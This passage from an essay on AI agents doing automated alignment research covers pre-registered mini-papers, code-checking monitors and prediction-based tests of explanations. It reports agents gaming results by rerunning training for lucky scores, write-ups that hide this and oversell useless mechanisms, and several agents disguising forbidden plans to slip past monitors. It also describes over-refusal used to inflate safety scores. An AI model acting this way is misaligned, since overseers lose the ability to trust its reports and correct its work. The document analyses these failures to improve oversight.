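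Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20%. But the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison. Starting the agents from the human ideas made no clear difference.

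In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. Sonnet could design training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic calls the new data roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its normal procedure. That overstates the achievement, because the normal procedure has to deal with much more than ten faults, and Sonnet was optimizing for the same automated audit that produced both percentages.

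### A short paper before every result

The agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues built a legibility requirement into the system. It works in this order:

1. The agent writes a short paper that covers the method, the motivation, at least five earlier works, the training objective, the data and the settings. It contains no results, because the agent hasn't trained anything yet.
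2. The system freezes the text, and later posts it unchanged beside the score. The agent can't invent a better reason after seeing what happened.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or answers from larger models.
4. Another monitor compares the paper with the code. It rejects the method if the code does something materially different, or if the paper omits a detail that a reader would need to repeat the work.
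5. Approval covers only that exact code. If the agent edits it, the checks start again, and the evaluator refuses to score anything unapproved.

This rule is stricter than the ones human researchers face, and it adds little work. It should produce accurate descriptions, which would improve on the original PPO paper, which mentioned nine changes only briefly or left them out. It also produces a rationale for every method, but the rationale is untested because the agent writes the paper before the experiment and the monitors only check that the text matches the code.

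The small model, Gemma-2-2B, would state a fact correctly when asked plainly, then contradict it when the user offered a $200 tip for a more welcome answer. The agent's best method for reducing this deception trained the model to give its plain answer under pressure too. It also used pairs of passages that were identical except for one statement, which was false in one passage and true in the other. The model learned to correct the false statement and to carry on from the true one. The agent reasoned that because only the truth of the statement differed, the model would have to respond to truth rather than learn to contradict whatever a user added.

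That rationale is sensible, and the method scored well, but the score doesn't show that the method works for that reason. The statements came from lists of only 50 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, so the model may have learned to check just those kinds of fact. The extra answers about pressured questions might also account for most of the gain.

One claim in the same paper seems to be wrong. The agent expected its safeguards to protect the model's ability to follow instructions "without a capability tax". But scores on a test of instruction-following fell by between 9.5 and 12 points with the method that Chen and colleagues report for deception, which is apparently this one. The system accepted the method because, with 200 test questions, the capability check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on this test fell for all ten reported methods. If the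 methods had no real effect and their results were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,024. The methods shared five target models and one set of questions, so the real chance is higher, but a small loss across the methods looks likely. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the study, makes the more cautious claim that the methods work while "largely preserving" general capability.

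For one fault, sycophancy, Chen and colleagues went further than giving a rationale. The winning method used activation steering to push the model's internal activity away from flattery, then trained the ordinary model to match the steered one. To find out what mattered, they repeated the whole search under restrictions. Agents that could use any data but only standard training on written answers closed 4.5% of the gap. When the agents could also train the model to match a full set of output probabilities, they closed 18.7%, compared with 26.4% for the unrestricted search. The training objective therefore seems to matter more than the data. This is more than anyone published about SwiGLU in 2020, but the evidence is rough because each restriction had only one run, and it concerns what the search needed rather than how the winning method works.

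### Methods that grew more complicated

The methods became harder to explain as the search went on. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the complexity of each mini-paper from 1 to 100, with the lowest band for one standard training step and the highest for six or more parts interacting over several stages. The grades rose over time for all ten faults.

The added parts may not have helped much. Later methods were more complex and scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. In the earlier weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues found that complexity levelled off while scores kept rising. They attributed the plateau to the agents' ablation studies, which had already removed most of the parts that did nothing. The two studies measured complexity differently, one mainly from code and the other from prose, so the contrast is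 only suggestive.

People who want an explanation could choose a simpler method and lose little. For two faults, Chen and colleagues used an auditing tool called Petri to test methods from different points in the rankings. In Petri, one model invents difficult conversations and grades the answers from 1 to 10, where lower scores are safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. They audited only four methods per fault, but much of the extra effort near the top of the rankings seems to have gone into raising benchmark scores rather than making the models safer.

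The agents' methods were also easy to follow because they were familiar. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judge rated as surprising, the new winner did as well or better on the benchmarks but did worse in the sycophancy audit. A search for less familiar methods would need better explanations than this one did.

### Write-ups that oversell

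Agents can also write misleading papers without stating anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for Sol's slower training, its method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and it seems to have drawn on older methods. Fable's method didn't help.

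The write-ups gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models described their new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did very little. They barely acknowledged the earlier work that their reasoning showed they had used. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate, but either way people had to check every result themselves.

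Anthropic's rule would have prevented some of this. An agent that must write its paper before training can't credit the mechanism for a lucky rerun, and a requirement to cite earlier work makes that work a little harder to ignore. But a monitor that compares the paper with the code would have approved the useless mechanisms, because the code did contain them, while an ablation would have shown that they didn't help.

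Anthropic's study found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods it examined. Most cases were reruns like Fable's, but in eight the agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the monitors by disguising it. One agent planned to copy the form of a benchmark and wrote in its reasoning, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the eight attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard. A monitor that read the agents' full reasoning afterwards found them, but someone who saw only the finished papers might have missed them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that future models may not reveal so much.

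### When readers reward a convincing account

If developers train agents to write explanations that readers accept, the agents may learn to be convincing instead of correct. In related work on persuasion, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning substantially increased misaligned behaviour when it rewarded models only for shifting beliefs. This behaviour included fabrication, some of it deceptive and some of it hallucinated. Guidance about strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded people could reduce the problem while making the models more persuasive. The same changes might help when developers train agents to write explanations.

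Using AI models as the readers would not remove the risk. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images as well as text. The judges saw 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, with no explanation, an ordinary one, a deliberately persuasive one, or an empty or unrelated one. According to the title, a plausible explanation was enough to mislead them. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 journal articles and found that ChatGPT gave higher quality scores to abstracts with phrases claiming novelty. The phrases may not have caused the higher scores, because those articles may have been more novel. But it would be unwise to train an agent on such scores before finding out whether the phrases raised them.

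A made-up example shows how little a reader's approval can be worth. Suppose one explanation in five is true, and readers accept 90% of true explanations and 60% of false ones. The share of accepted explanations that are true is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 27\%$$

If training makes the false ones just as convincing, the share falls back to 20%, and approval tells people nothing.

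### Testing an explanation by its predictions

A stricter rule would judge an explanation by what it predicts. The designer, whether a person or an AI system, would have to predict the result of changing the design in a new way, or name conditions in which the design should fail, before anyone ran the relevant experiment. Someone else would then run it.

The change has to be one for which rival explanations predict different results. Several explanations fit the fact that batch normalization speeds up training, so the noise experiment was needed to provide evidence against internal covariate shift. A good test for the deception method would be to remove the true statements and train again. If the agent was right, the model should start to "correct" things that are true. Testers could also plant false statements of a kind that the 50 facts didn't cover. If the method taught the model to respond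 to truth in general, the model should still correct them.

The deception method trains the model to stick to what it already treats as true, so it shouldn't make the model more accurate about facts it gets wrong when asked plainly. It might even make the model more likely to stick to those mistakes. A designer who wrote this down in advance would have told users about a limit that the benchmark scores didn't show.

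Five correct yes-or-no predictions would be much better evidence than a reader's approval. Someone guessing would get all five right once in 32 attempts. Suppose again that one explanation in five is true, and that a true one passes 80% of the time. Then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times \frac{1}{32}} \approx 86\%$$

of the explanations that pass are true. This assumes that false explanations do no better than chance, which won't hold if the designer can pick easy questions. Anyone can predict that a method will stop working without its training data.

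To guard against easy questions, testers could compare two forecasters. One would see only the description of the design and its past scores, while the other would also see the explanation. Let $d_k$ and $e_k$ be their predictions for experiment $k$, and $r_k$ the actual result. Over $K$ experiments, the explanation is worth

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(d_k - r_k)^2 - (e_k - r_k)^2\right]$$

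If this is zero or less, the explanation may still be true, but it hasn't helped anyone predict what the design will do. A question with an obvious answer adds nothing, because both forecasters get it right.

Anthropic's system already does most of what this requires. It freezes a paper before training and keeps the evaluator separate from the agents, so the designers could add a section for predictions to the paper and have the evaluator choose some of the experiments. But people still have to think of the important questions. In one case, Chen and colleagues correctly expected that agents might make a model look safe by teaching it to refuse harmless requests, so they added a check for this in advance. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the method with the highest safety score, 48, failed that check, and the best method that passed all the checks scored 22. Of the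 73 methods the system rejected, 69 had made the model refuse too much.

### How much anyone can understand

If a legibility requirement meant complete understanding, no useful neural network would meet it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, has tried to understand some of the smallest networks that do anything interesting. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of them, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters but did not succeed.

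That network reads ten numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second largest. It has 16 internal units. A network of this kind with $d$ units and $n$ numbers has

$$d + d^2 + nd$$

parameters, which comes to $16 + 256 + 160 = 432$. A programmer could write code for the task in a minute, but training found some other way of doing it.

ARC defines success unusually precisely. It treats an explanation as an estimate of a network's performance, derived from the network's structure without running it on examples. A crude explanation might estimate that a network choosing between ten positions is right 10% of the time. A better one gets closer to the true accuracy with the same amount of computation. Full understanding is a stricter standard, which requires the explanation to leave very little to coincidence. ARC measures coincidence in bits, so a 1-in-1,024 accident counts as 10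 bits, and the total must not exceed the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

Ordinary testing sets a surprisingly high bar for such estimates. If a network is right 90% of the time, a test on 10,000 random examples typically measures its accuracy to within

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003$$

or 0.3 percentage points, and takes almost no time on a network this small. Hilton writes that deriving an equally accurate estimate from the structure of the 432-parameter network, with the same computation, would be a major research breakthrough. For measuring average performance, testing is far ahead of explanation. Explanation could be most valuable for very rare failures, which random testing misses, and ARC's researchers have that use in mind.

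AlgZoo is weaker evidence against explaining designs, because its networks are sets of trained weights and a design such as Lion is not. The difficulty of explaining trained weights applies directly to neural networks that serve as optimizers. It also means nobody should expect an explanation of a dataset to trace its effect through every weight of a large model. The previous test requires much less, because its predictions concern only one effect of one component.

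### Explanations worth having

Theorists may find it easier to explain training as a whole than in detail. The research programme called learning mechanics looks for laws that govern overall quantities, such as the loss or the best learning rate, without tracking individual weights, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. One such law gives the level at which curvature settles for a given step size, and another gives the adjustment to Adam's learning rate for a network's width. Engineers can easily check these laws and use them to choose settings. These laws would probably help with optimizers and architectures much more than with rewards, where the question is what kind of answer earns a high score.

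Some correct explanations have little practical value. Researchers have written many papers on double descent, in which a model's error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again as the model gets bigger. The effect is easiest to produce in controlled experiments. If engineers rarely see it in real training, even a perfect theory of it won't change what they do, unless it supports a broader theory they can use. A legibility requirement that accepted any true explanation could lead to many explanations of little practical use. Judging explanations by their predictions about the actual design would discourage this.

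Researchers can also plan for useful explanations before the search begins, as Lion's discoverers did by limiting their search to readable programs. A search could deduct points for every part that an ablation shows to be useless, or prefer the simpler of two methods with similar scores. These measures restrict what the search can find, but losing the complicated methods that Anthropic's agents wrote late in their searches might have mattered little.

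### Cost, delay and legibility training

Explaining every candidate would be wasteful, but explaining the winners looks affordable, at least for small models. In the August study, 150 methods at half an hour each took about 75 GPU-hours of training. The winning deception method had six kinds of training example. Removing each kind in turn, and training the full and reduced versions three times each, would take

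$$(6 + 1) \times 3 \times 0.5 = 10.5 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

or 14% on top of the search. This wouldn't cover every interaction between the parts, but it would show which ones the method could do without. For people's time, at the $150 an hour that the study paid its researchers, an hour with each of the 1,601 mini-papers would cost about $240,000. An hour with each of the ten winners would cost $1,500.

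The delay would also be modest for training data of the kind that Sonnet wrote for Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 datasets in 60 hours, so ten more experiments at that pace would take about half a day. For a component that affects a model's whole initial training, developers would have to test the explanation on small models and accept some doubt about whether it holds at full size.

Future AI systems may find methods that people can't follow at all. Wen and colleagues reported in April that their agents' ideas were still understandable, and took people far less time to check than to invent. But they expect that rewarding agents only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, so that science becomes "merely hill-climbing". They suggest legibility training, which would reward agents for work that people can understand, but they give it only one sentence and don't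 say how to calculate the reward.

The choice of what to reward matters most. Readers' approval would be easy to collect, but rewarding it would encourage the kind of write-up that Epoch AI received. Rewarding correct predictions would be safer but would take more compute, since every prediction needs an experiment. If training runs were as short as those in the August study, testing five predictions from each of 1,000 papers would take 2,500 GPU-hours, less than Epoch AI gave each model for a single attempt. An agent might still learn to choose methods that are easy to predict over methods that work better, so the reward would also have to depend on performance.

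Developers would also need to decide whether to grade an agent's reasoning or only its finished paper. Chen and colleagues suggest training agents to be more monitorable. But if training rewarded reasoning for looking clear and honest, agents might stop writing down plans like the one to defend a copied benchmark, and still carry them out. It would be safer to grade only the finished paper, by its predictions, because the monitor found the cheating in the reasoning.
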